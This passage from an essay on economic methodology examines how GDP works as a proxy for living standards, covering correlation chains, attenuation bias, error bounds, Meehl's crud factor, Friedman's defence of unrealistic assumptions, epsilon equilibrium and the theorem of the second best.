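The actual bounds on GDP are far too loose for this. In Jones and Klenow's 13 countries, one country needed about three times another's GDP per person before its welfare was certain to be higher, and hardly any policy triples GDP. This may be too pessimistic for changes within one country, because an error that stays the same cancels out:

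change in measure = change in target + change in error.

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. Likewise, a proxy with a constant error still shows correctly how much a policy changed the quantity it stands for. The measured change will be wrong if the policy also changes the error, as a policy that makes people work longer would.

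### Working hours

One theory is that labour rules that lead people to work more raise the standard of living. In Jones and Klenow's surveys, American GDP per person was 49 percent higher than French, but Americans also worked far longer hours. The French produced about 10 percent more per hour, so the longer hours account for the whole gap. The American approach looks much better by GDP than by Jones and Klenow's utility formula, which cuts the American lead to roughly 35 percent when it adjusts only for the difference in average leisure, and to about 21 percent when it also adjusts for inequality in working hours.

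The same formula shows that the choice of outcome can also change the direction of the result. Suppose people are awake for 16 hours a day, their output and consumption are proportional to the hours they work, and a policy makes them work 10 percent more.

| | Part-time worker | Full-time worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 900 → 990 | 1,800 → 1,980 |
| Change in output | +10% | +10% |
| Utility from extra consumption | +0.095 | +0.095 |
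| Utility from lost leisure | −0.035 | −0.142 |
| Change in welfare, as a share of consumption | +6.2% | −4.5% |

The policy raises output by 10 percent in both cases, but it makes the part-time worker better off and the full-time worker worse off. A study that measured only GDP would count the policy as a success for both workers. On these assumptions, longer hours start to reduce welfare at about 1,550 hours a year. The figure depends on how much people dislike work, and someone who freely chose the extra hours would probably gain from them.

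### Chains of correlations

Researchers often reason that if a policy correlates with GDP, and GDP correlates with the standard of living, then the policy must correlate with the standard of living. This doesn't follow. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between the policy and GDP, and *r*₂ the correlation between GDP and the standard of living. The correlation between the policy and the standard of living can be as low as

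*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

It can be as high as the same expression with a plus sign in the middle.

*When is correlation transitive?*, a post on LessWrong, gives a short proof. Rescale all three quantities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call GDP *G*. We can then split each of the other two into a part that follows GDP and a part that is uncorrelated with it:

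- policy = *r*₁*G* + √(1 − *r*₁²) *U*
- standard of living = *r*₂*G* + √(1 − *r*₂²) *V*.

Here *U* and *V* also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives the correlation we want:

*r*₁*r*₂ + √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)) × (correlation of *U* and *V*).

The correlation of *U* and *V* can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives the two limits.

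With correlations of 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation between the policy and living standards can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so we don't know whether the policy goes with higher or lower living standards. The correlation is near the bottom of this range if the policy is linked to GDP mainly through things that don't affect living standards, or that harm them.

Good Morning America gives a real baseball example from a 2001 article by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. Among New York Yankees players, those with more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to have more home runs. But players with more triples tended to have fewer home runs. Fast runners hit triples and strong batters hit home runs, and both kinds of player get plenty of hits.

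The lower limit is positive only when *r*₁² + *r*₂² is more than 1. If GDP correlates with the standard of living at 0.98, the policy must correlate with GDP above about 0.2 to guarantee that it also correlates positively with the standard of living. That requirement is easy to meet. Among similar countries, however, the correlation between GDP and welfare might be 0.8 or 0.52, and the policy would then have to correlate with GDP above 0.6 or 0.85. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, calculated how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a third of a given size, and considered what this means for linking variables from different studies. The formula assumes that both correlations come from the same cases, so it doesn't apply directly when the studies cover different countries or years.

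The worst case may be unlikely. The LessWrong post also shows that if three quantities are unrelated except for the two known correlations, the third correlation should be *r*₁*r*₂ on average. That is 0.4 in the example, so a positive correlation is a reasonable guess. But the expected correlation is much smaller when the known ones are weak. If both are 0.3, it is only 0.09.

Commenters on the post reply that it is better to ask what causes the correlations. If the policy is connected with the standard of living only through GDP, and the average standard of living rises linearly with GDP, the effects multiply, as *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) proves. If the policy raises GDP per person by $1,000, and each extra dollar of GDP goes with 80 cents more in living standards, the policy goes with an $800 gain. The first condition resembles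 Prentice's main requirement for a surrogate endpoint. Longer working hours violate it because they reduce leisure as well as raising GDP.

### Attenuation

Researchers also use GDP as a proxy for a cause. Suppose the theory is that a higher standard of living leads people to have fewer children, and a researcher tests it by comparing birth rates with GDP per person. If GDP per person differs from the standard of living by random errors, the estimated effect will be too small, which statisticians call *attenuation*.

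It happens because countries with very high GDP figures include more than their share of overestimates, and countries with very low figures include more than their share of underestimates. Their true living standards are closer together than the figures suggest, so the researcher divides the difference in birth rates by too large a gap. When the errors are unrelated to everything else,

estimated effect = true effect × variance of target / (variance of target + variance of error).

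If the errors have half the variance of the target, the estimate is two-thirds of the true effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) derives the formula for this reduction and uses it to bound the true effect. If we somehow know that the target accounts for at least two-thirds of the proxy's variance, the true effect is between 1 and 1.5 times the estimate.

Random errors in the outcome don't shrink the estimate in this way. They make it less precise, but they cancel out on average.

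Bellemare mentions that a colleague called attenuation "the good kind of bias", because the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. Attenuation is more of a problem when the proxy is included to rule out another explanation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether schooling reduces birth rates, and includes GDP to account for living standards. Because GDP measures living standards imperfectly, some of their effect will show up as an effect of schooling. Bollinger and Minier (2015), in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*, found that including all the available proxies minimises this kind of bias.

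### Errors that are not random

Errors that follow a pattern can bias an estimate in either direction. The estimated effect of one unit is half the true effect if the measure always equals twice the target, and twice the true effect if the measure always equals half the target.

A proxy's errors can also be related to the outcome for other reasons. Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, gives the example of using years of schooling to measure how much people have learned. More able people tend to learn faster, so they tend to have spent fewer years in school than others who have learned as much. They also tend to earn more. The error in the proxy is therefore related to earnings even among people who have learned the same amount.

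Even a well-trained model's predictions can mislead when they stand in for the outcome being tested. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) analyses a common method for evaluating social programmes with data such as satellite images. Researchers train a model to predict an outcome, such as household income, from the images, then compare its predictions for places with and without the programme. If the images contain no information about income, the model predicts the same average everywhere. The estimated effect is then zero with a tiny margin of error, which looks like strong evidence that the programme did nothing. The method is generally biased even when the images are informative.

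### Bounding the damage

Economists have several ways to bound the true effect when a proxy stands in for the cause. The oldest comes from the Italian statistician Corrado Gini in 1921. If the errors are random, the true effect lies between two estimates. One comes from predicting the outcome from the proxy, and the other from predicting the proxy from the outcome and inverting the result. When both variables have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is *r*, the limits are *r* and 1/*r*. The true effect is therefore between 0.5 and 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and between 0.1 and 10 if it is 0.1. Erickson notes that researchers rarely use Gini's bound because the range is often too wide.

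Gini's bound also requires that the errors be uncorrelated with everything else that affects the outcome. Without that assumption or a replacement, the data put no limits on the effect. Pratt and Krasker (1986), in *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, replaced it with a minimum correlation between the proxy and the target. From that minimum they derived limits on each estimated effect, whatever else the errors are correlated with. They also showed how to find the smallest correlation that guarantees the right sign. With only one explanatory variable, the condition is that the two squared correlations add up to more than 1, as for a chain of correlations.

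Erickson instead limited how strongly the error in the proxy could be correlated with the other influences on the outcome. In the example where the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.5, Gini's limits on the true effect are 0.5 and 2. If the error correlation could be as high as 0.3, Erickson's formulas widen that range only slightly, to between 0.46 and 2.17. But if it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 or more, the true effect could be any number, positive or negative.

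These methods all need information that isn't in the data on the proxy and the outcome. A researcher might get it by calibrating the proxy or by knowing how the errors arise. Picking a minimum correlation because it gives the desired sign would defeat the purpose.

Economists often use estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of how well each crop could grow in each place. Araujo and Possebom (2025), in *Potato Potahto in the FAO-GAEZ Productivity Measures*, found that allowing for errors in these estimates can change the conclusions of well-known studies. The estimates come from a model of climate, soil and plant growth, which the FAO has revised several times. Between the third and fourth versions, the estimated area of China suitable for potatoes increased by 700 percent, and Norway and Iraq went from little or no suitable land to a lot.

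Araujo and Possebom used both versions as proxies for true productivity. They assumed that its effect was not negative, that the errors in the two versions were positively correlated with each other, and that neither was correlated with other influences on the outcome. But they let the errors depend on productivity itself. They then re-examined three studies:

- *Potatoes.* Nunn and Qian had found that the arrival of the potato increased population in the Old World. After allowing for errors, the data no longer ruled out zero effect.
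- *Cotton.* Acharya and colleagues had linked land suited to cotton, and through it slavery, to a higher Republican vote share in the American South today. This result also became compatible with zero effect.
- *Soybeans.* Bustos and colleagues had studied how genetically modified soybeans changed the structure of Brazil's economy. Their finding held up.

The first two results show that the original evidence was weaker than it looked, because it relied on treating a model's output as true productivity. Potatoes and cotton may still have had an effect.

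### Predicting a direction or a value

A theory that predicts only that a policy will raise GDP is easy to confirm by accident. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that more precise measurements make a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. This is because a theory in physics usually predicts a number, while one in psychology often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The true difference between two groups is almost never exactly zero, so a precise enough experiment will nearly always find one. If we paired theories with experiments at random, the difference would be in the predicted direction about half the time.

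Meehl compares this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. The point is easy to overlook, even though he italicized it in his first paragraph. A statistics blogger admits in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) to not having noticed it before.

To see how much the kind of prediction matters, we can suppose that a theory has a 20 percent chance of being true and that, if it is false, the policy is equally likely to change GDP by any amount from −5 to +5 percent. We also assume for now that GDP changes by exactly as much as the standard of living.

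| Prediction | Chance that a false theory passes | Probability of the theory after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP rises | 50% | 33% |
| GDP rises by 3%, give or take 0.5 | 10% | 71% |
| GDP rises by 3%, give or take 0.25 | 5% | 83% |

Suppose the change in GDP can differ from the change in the standard of living by up to 1 percentage point. A theory that predicts a 3 percent rise in the standard of living, give or take 0.5, is then compatible with any rise in GDP from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. A false theory passes this test 30 percent of the time, and passing raises the theory's probability to only 45 percent. If the difference has no known limit, the theory's supporters can attribute any failed prediction to that difference.

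Meehl later gave the name *crud factor* to the tendency of everything in the social sciences to correlate with everything else. In 1966, he and David Lykken examined questionnaires from 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. They compared 45 variables, such as birth order, religion, hobbies and career plans, and found statistically significant relationships in 92 percent of the 990 pairs. For example, 83 percent of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 percent of Lutherans. The relationships were real, not accidents of sampling, but a researcher could have used almost any of them to "confirm" some theory.

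Meehl calculated that even a study with only 37 people in each group would confirm a worthless theory about one time in three if the typical correlation between unrelated traits is 0.30. Researchers who see a 5 percent significance level often expect this to happen only one time in 20.

Meehl admitted that nobody knew the average size of the crud factor, and he applied the argument mainly to observational studies. Random assignment removes many accidental correlations, but most comparisons of GDP between countries don't have it, and rich countries differ from poor ones in almost every way. Finding that a policy is more common in rich countries is therefore very weak evidence that it makes people better off.

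### Agreement among several proxies

Researchers can reply that they don't rely on GDP alone. If a policy is also associated with longer lives, taller children and less hunger, it would be odd to dismiss all this evidence just because each measure has flaws.

Agreement among several imperfect measures can be strong evidence. Suppose each of four measures has a 70 percent chance of moving in the same direction as the standard of living, and their errors are independent. All four will rise 24 percent of the time when the standard of living rises, but only 0.8 percent of the time when it falls. Someone who initially thought a rise and a fall equally likely should therefore be about 97 percent confident that the standard of living rose after seeing all four rise. But if the four measures are always wrong together, they provide no more evidence than one, and that confidence should be only 70 percent.

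*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) shows that combining proxies also reduces attenuation. Suppose the random error in each proxy has the same variance as the target. One proxy gives half the true effect, the average of four gives 80 percent, and the average of ten gives 91 percent. But if half of each proxy's error variance comes from an error they all share, averaging never gives more than two-thirds of the true effect, no matter how many proxies are used.

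Broad indexes of development often agree for reasons that have little to do with a particular policy. In *GDP is Inevitable*, the pseudonymous writer Cremieux explains this with a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. When many quantities are positively correlated, any two weighted sums of them become more strongly correlated as the number of quantities grows. If every pair of quantities has a correlation of 0.5, two equally weighted indexes of ten items each have a correlation of 0.91, even with no items in common. Some indexes also include GDP itself. So a second such index that ranks the same countries highly adds little to the first.

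The measures provide strong joint support only if they have different weaknesses and the policy doesn't push their errors in the same direction. A policy that makes people work longer may raise GDP, household spending and tax revenue, but none of these includes the lost leisure. A survey of how people spend their time would be more informative than a fourth measure of money. Researchers should also choose the measures before seeing the results and report every one, because someone who tries 20 and reports only the four that rose will find support for almost anything.

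If researchers measure every part of the standard of living directly, they may not need a proxy for the whole. Under Sen's dominance rule, a policy raises the standard of living if it gives people more income, better health and more leisure, and makes nothing else that matters worse. With longer working hours, people gain income but lose leisure, so the rule doesn't apply and we have to decide how much the leisure is worth.

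## When approximately true assumptions give approximately true conclusions

Economists also use "approximation" for the assumptions of their theories. Hardly any believe that managers solve equations to set prices, but many would call it a reasonable approximation that firms maximise their profits. If we knew that every firm earns at least 99 percent of its maximum possible profit, we would have an error bound on the assumption, but we would still have to work out how wrong the theory's conclusions about prices, wages or the effects of a tax could be.

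### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

In the 1940s, economists argued in the *American Economic Review* about whether managers decide by comparing the cost of producing one more unit with the revenue from selling it. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, called the question largely irrelevant. He argued that no theory's assumptions are fully realistic, so we should ask whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand". In his view, we can find out only by checking the theory's predictions.

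Friedman's main example is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, *s* = ½*gt*², where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thinks it is foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero, because the same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot or 0.0075 tons per square inch. We can only ask how well the formula works. It gives 2 seconds for a compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof, which is nearly right, but it is far off for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, although the air is thinner there. The formula gives 25 seconds for the first 10,000 feet, but a baseball would take about twice as long.

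Friedman concludes that a theory should specify how large its errors are in different circumstances, which he calls "an essential part of the hypothesis". Physicists can supply these error bounds for falling bodies because they have a more general theory that includes air resistance. Economists seldom have a comparable theory for firms, so they must rely on how well the theory has predicted in the past, which may be a poor guide to the effects of an untried policy.

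Herbert Simon thought Friedman had left out a premise, that a theory's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. He called this the principle of continuity of approximation in *Testability and Approximation* (2007), an essay he wrote for a 1962 symposium. Simon considered unrealistic assumptions a necessary evil, tolerable only when this principle holds. To use the principle, we have to know how far real firms are from the assumptions. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other leading economists had placed the study of how people actually make decisions outside their field.

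### Negligible, absent or left for later

The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought that Friedman had run together three kinds of assumption. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, named them negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, illustrates similar distinctions with a model of an economy that has no foreign trade. An economist who uses this model might mean any of these:

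- *Negligibility.* The country trades, but too little to matter for the purpose.
- *Domain.* The model applies only to countries that don't trade.
- *Heuristic.* Leaving out trade keeps the first version of the model simple, and a later version will include it.

Suppose people spend 60 cents of every extra dollar they receive. In a model where nobody buys imports, an extra dollar of government spending raises incomes by 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or $2.50. If people spend a share *m* of each extra dollar on imports instead of local goods, incomes rise by only 1/(0.4 + *m*) dollars. When *m* is 0.02, the rise is $2.38, so the model's estimate is 5 percent too high. When *m* is 0.3, the rise is $1.43, and the estimate is 75 percent too high.

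The negligibility claim is reasonable for the first country and badly wrong for the second. It is the only one of the three claims that puts a bound on the error. The domain claim applies to neither country, since both trade, and the heuristic claim is only a plan for further work.

Musgrave suspected that economists switch from one claim to another when criticized, without noticing. An economist might start by saying that trade is negligible. When a critic points out that imports are large, the economist replies that the model is only for closed economies. When the critic asks where those are, the economist says the model was only a first step. Each reply may be sensible, but once the economist gives up the claim that trade is negligible, there is no longer any reason to call the model's answer approximately right for a country that trades.

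Friedman's example of the ball and feather fits the negligibility claim well, but Mäki argues that Friedman drew the wrong comparison with firms. In the physics, gravity is the force under study, and the vacuum assumption removes all other forces. In a theory of firms, profit-seeking corresponds to gravity, and the vacuum corresponds to the assumption that managers have no other motives, such as prestige or an easy life. So an economist who uses the analogy has to show that those other motives have little effect.

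### Two meanings of "a reasonable approximation"

In Angry Bear's *What is a Good Approximation?*, a post on an economics blog, Robert Waldmann argues that economists confuse two meanings of "a reasonable approximation":

- The claim is hard to reject. Direct tests turn up only subtle and disputable evidence against it.
- The claim is safe to rely on. Everything that would follow if it were exactly true is approximately true.

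Waldmann thinks that people ordinarily have the second meaning in mind, while economists offer evidence only for the first.

Waldmann's example is the efficient markets hypothesis. A stock market is *informationally efficient* if nobody can systematically make money by spotting mispriced shares. It is *allocatively efficient* if the price of each share accurately reflects the company's future earnings, so that money goes where it is most productive. In standard models, exact informational efficiency implies allocative efficiency. But Waldmann argues that approximate informational efficiency doesn't imply even approximate allocative efficiency. Nobody can detect an anomaly in returns of about 1 percent a year, partly because economists don't know exactly how much extra return a risky share should earn. Yet a market with an anomaly that small can still be grossly allocatively inefficient.

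The arithmetic of share prices shows how this could happen. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year, the dividend will grow by 3 percent a year forever, and investors should earn 5 percent a year on a share this risky. The share is then worth 1/(0.05 − 0.03) = $50. Now suppose it always sells for 100 times the coming year's dividend, so its price today is $100. Buyers earn 1 percent a year from the dividend and 3 percent from growth, or 4 percent in total. The price is twice what it should be, but buyers' annual return is only one percentage point lower than it should be.

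If the share's annual return has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average return over *n* years is 20/√*n*. A researcher would need a standard error of roughly half a point to detect the anomaly, and that would take 1,600 years of data. While the anomaly goes undetected, the company can raise twice as much money per share as its prospects justify and spend it on projects that earn 4 percent when the money could earn 5 percent elsewhere.

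This shows that tiny anomalies can coexist with large misallocation, not that real markets misprice companies by a factor of two. But economists can't avoid the problem by insisting that markets are exactly efficient. As a commenter on Angry Bear points out, nobody would look for mispriced shares if they never found any, and this search keeps prices accurate.

### How large the error becomes

Waldmann blames the mistake on a general belief that small changes in assumptions lead to small changes in conclusions. This belief is false as a general rule, but it is true of many models, and for those we can calculate how large the error in the conclusion might be. Let *c*(*a*) be the conclusion that a model gives when its assumption has the value *a*. Suppose there is a number *L* such that, for any two values in the domain,

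|*c*(*a*) − *c*(*a*′)| ≤ *L* × |*a* − *a*′|.

Suppose a model has Lipschitz constant *L* and is correct except for one assumed value. If that value is off by at most *e*, the conclusion is off by at most *Le*.

In the example of government spending, the model without trade assumes that *m* is zero. The error in its answer is

1/0.4 − 1/(0.4 + *m*) = *m*/(0.4 × (0.4 + *m*)) ≤ 6.25*m*,

so *L* is 6.25. If imports take at most 2 cents of each extra dollar, the answer is too high by at most 12.5 cents, and we can rely on this before anyone tests the model's predictions.

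The share price has no *L* that works for every rate of return. For returns of 8 percent or more, changing the return by one percentage point changes the price of a share with a $1 dividend by less than $4. But lowering the return from 5 to 4 percent raises the price by $50, and as the return falls toward the 3 percent growth rate, the price rises without limit.

Even a very small error in an assumption can make a large difference to the conclusion. *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* (Hammerton and Patra 2022) gives the example of a financial adviser who recommends putting $1,000 into a pension because the government will match it, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches each dollar, the saver misses out on $100 of matching money. If it pays a single $1,000 to anyone who contributes at least $1,000, the saver gets nothing from the government, and neither would someone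 who was one dollar short.

Errors can also grow from one step of an argument to the next. If each of four steps has an *L* of 3, a 1 percent error at the start could become an 81 percent error by the end. The errors might partly cancel, but we can't count on that without knowing more about them. Another commenter on Angry Bear describes the usual precaution, which is to avoid long chains of reasoning and check the result of each step against data.

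### Duhem's bull

Pierre Duhem made a similar demand of physicists in 1906, in a passage quoted by Guillaume (2011) in *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*. He argues that it is no use to a physicist to know only that a conclusion is exactly true when its premise is exactly true. Somebody must also prove that the conclusion is approximately true when the premise is approximately true, and set limits on the error in the conclusion.

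His example comes from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A small object moves along the straightest possible path over a surface shaped like a bull's forehead, with horns and ears that stretch to infinity. Some paths circle the right horn forever, and others circle it for a time before going off to infinity along a horn or an ear. If we know the object's exact starting position and direction, we can deduce mathematically which kind of path it will follow.

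But any measurement leaves a small range of possible starting positions and directions. However small that range is, for each horn or ear it includes some that would send the object off to infinity along it. If we measure more precisely, the paths that still do this make more turns around the right horn before they leave. Duhem concludes that the deduction is "forever unutilizable" for a physicist who wants to know whether the object will ever leave.

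The same physicist might still predict the next few turns. Suppose an error in position triples with each turn. An initial error of a millionth of a metre is still less than a millimetre after six turns, but after 13 turns it is about 1.6 metres. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about six turns. So the error bound is useful for a limited number of turns, but not for predicting the final outcome.

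### Approximate equilibrium

Waldmann gives a search term, "epsilon equilibrium", as evidence that the general belief is false. The economist Roy Radner used this idea in 1980 to study how a few firms might keep prices high without a binding agreement. The mathematics is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

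Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price every month for 100 months. The table gives one firm's monthly profit.

| | Rival charges high price | Rival charges low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high price | $3,000 | $0 |
| Firm charges low price | $4,000 | $1,000 |

In an *equilibrium*, neither firm can increase its total profit by changing its own plan. If firms maximise profits exactly, both charge the low price every month. Otherwise, there would be a last month in which either firm charged the high price. A firm charging the high price that month could make $1,000 more by cutting its price, and it would lose nothing afterwards, because both firms were going to charge the low price anyway. So the plans would not be an equilibrium. The theory therefore predicts that each firm makes $1,000 a month.

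Now suppose each firm plans to charge the high price until its rival cuts, and the low price from then on. Each makes $300,000 over the 100 months. If one firm changed its plan, it could make at most $301,000, by cutting its price in the final month. Cutting a month earlier would bring in only $299,000. Each firm is within $1,000 of its maximum, or an average of $10 a month. This is an *approximate equilibrium*, or epsilon equilibrium, where epsilon is the most that either firm could gain by changing its plan.

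Each firm earns 99.7 percent of the most it could, given its rival's plan, so an accountant would struggle to show that it was not maximising profits. But it makes $3,000 a month instead of the predicted $1,000, and customers pay the high price for all 100 months. An error of $10 a month in the assumption leads to an error of $2,000 a month in the conclusion. Over 1,000 months, the error in the assumption would shrink to $1 a month without reducing the error in the conclusion.

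If firms only approximately maximise profit, the theory no longer gives a definite answer. High prices are an approximate equilibrium, but so are the low price every month and many patterns in between. If we know that neither firm would pass up as much as $1,000 over the whole period, and that the firms don't choose their prices at random, then they must charge the low price every month. But economists don't usually know firms nearly that precisely.

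Letting the game go on forever doesn't help. When there is no final month, high prices can be an exact equilibrium if the firms care enough about future profits. The infinite game is therefore not the limit of the long finite games, as with Norton's stretched ellipsoids.

### The theorem of the second best

People also reason from approximations when they can't have what they think is ideal. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, an economy in which every market is competitive is efficient. But an economy with more competitive markets isn't necessarily more efficient than one with fewer, as Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. Their *theorem of the second best* is that when one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be best.

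Suppose each unit of a product costs $20 to make and causes $30 of harm through pollution. The price buyers will pay starts at $100 and falls by $1 with each unit sold. The best outcome requires both competition and a $30 tax on pollution. The table shows what happens with and without each. The net benefit is the product's value to buyers minus the cost of making it and the harm from pollution.

| Market | Pollution tax | Units sold | Net benefit |
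|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | None | 40 | $1,200 |
| Competition | None | 80 | $800 |
| Monopoly | $30 | 25 | $938 |
| Competition | $30 | 50 | $1,250 |

With neither condition met, so that there is a monopoly and pollution is untaxed, the outcome is within 4 percent of the best possible. Meeting only one condition makes the outcome much worse. A monopolist restricts sales to keep the price up, which also limits pollution. Breaking up the monopoly without taxing pollution therefore leads to too many sales, and taxing the monopolist's pollution leads to too few.

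Suppose we want to maximize *f*(*x*, *z*), but *z* is stuck at the wrong value. The best *x* is the one at which a small change in *x* no longer affects *f*. If the effect of *x* depends on *z*, as the effect of competition depends on the tax, the best *x* usually changes with *z*. If *f* is just *g*(*x*) + *h*(*z*), the best *x* is the same for every *z*.

Hammerton and Patra think philosophers have made too much of this theorem. It shows only that if one condition fails, we can't assume that we should keep to the others, but some read it as showing that we should violate them all. The theorem also applies only to smooth functions, so it doesn't cover choices that depend on, say, the colour of a car.

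They contrast two patients. The first needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. Each treatment helps without the other, so if the drops are out of stock, the rub is still worth having. The second patient needs one pill for a serious heart condition and another to control the first pill's side effects. Because these treatments interact, taking only one may not be a good idea.

Hammerton and Patra conclude that being closer to the ideal is a good guide when each condition helps regardless of the others and small changes don't cause sudden jumps. The guide doesn't have to be perfect. Plain gold coins rank exactly the same by weight as by market value. Weight is only a fairly good guide to the value of gold jewellery, because workmanship also matters, and it is almost useless for comparing a new coin with a bangle that Princess Diana wore.

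A critic might object that reasoning from similarity is never necessary, because anyone who knows how the conditions combine can calculate the best option directly. Hammerton and Patra reply, fairly, that people often know which features matter and in which direction, but not how to combine them. In that case, closeness to the ideal is a proxy for value. Using it makes a ranking more likely to be right but doesn't limit how bad the chosen option could be.

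### Confirming an idealized theory

If everyone knows that a theory's assumptions are false, it is hard to see what a successful test could confirm. The philosopher Ronald Laymon gave an answer in the 1980s. Liu, in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*, considers it the best available, despite its flaws. On Laymon's account, an idealized theory is confirmed if making its assumptions more realistic brings its predictions closer to what experimenters observe. In the strict version of the test, each more realistic version of the theory must give a prediction closer to the measured value than the one before.

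Economists can use a test like this too. In the nineteenth century, Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a single town on a flat, equally fertile plain with no rivers. In his model, farmers weigh the cost of transport against the price of land, so different kinds of farming form rings around the town. As Mäki notes, actual land use is far less regular, but economists can add rivers, hills and other towns to the model. If these additions bring its pattern closer to the real one, this is some evidence that von Thünen was right about land prices and transport costs.

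The strict version is too demanding, as the ideal gas law illustrates. The law assumes that molecules have no size and don't attract each other. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a litre at 300 kelvin, it predicts a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, but the measured pressure is about 21.7. Johannes van der Waals's standard correction for the size of the molecules raises the prediction to 25.7, and adding his correction for their attraction lowers it to 22.1. The errors from the two false assumptions partly offset each other, like those from the monopoly and the untaxed pollution, so correcting only for size makes the prediction worse. Liu suggests requiring only that the predictions eventually approach the measured value.

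He also points out that researchers can work in the other direction, by making the experiment more like the theory. Newton's first law implies that a sliding block would never stop without friction. Nobody can remove all friction, but the block slides further each time an experimenter reduces it. This approach makes sense for friction, since a body could exist without it, but less sense for the ideal gas, since no real molecule could have zero size. Liu therefore compares the ideal gas law to a map that leads to better theories, and doesn't regard it as a true law.

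Successful tests of either kind still leave some conclusions open. Liu imagines a rival to Newton's law in which a body left entirely alone slows down slightly. If it loses a fraction e^(−30) of its speed each second, less than one part in ten trillion, no experiment with sliding blocks could distinguish the two laws, and they give practically the same answer for any journey on Earth. But a body that starts at one metre per second would never get further than about 11 trillion metres under the rival law, while under Newton's there is no limit to how far it would go.
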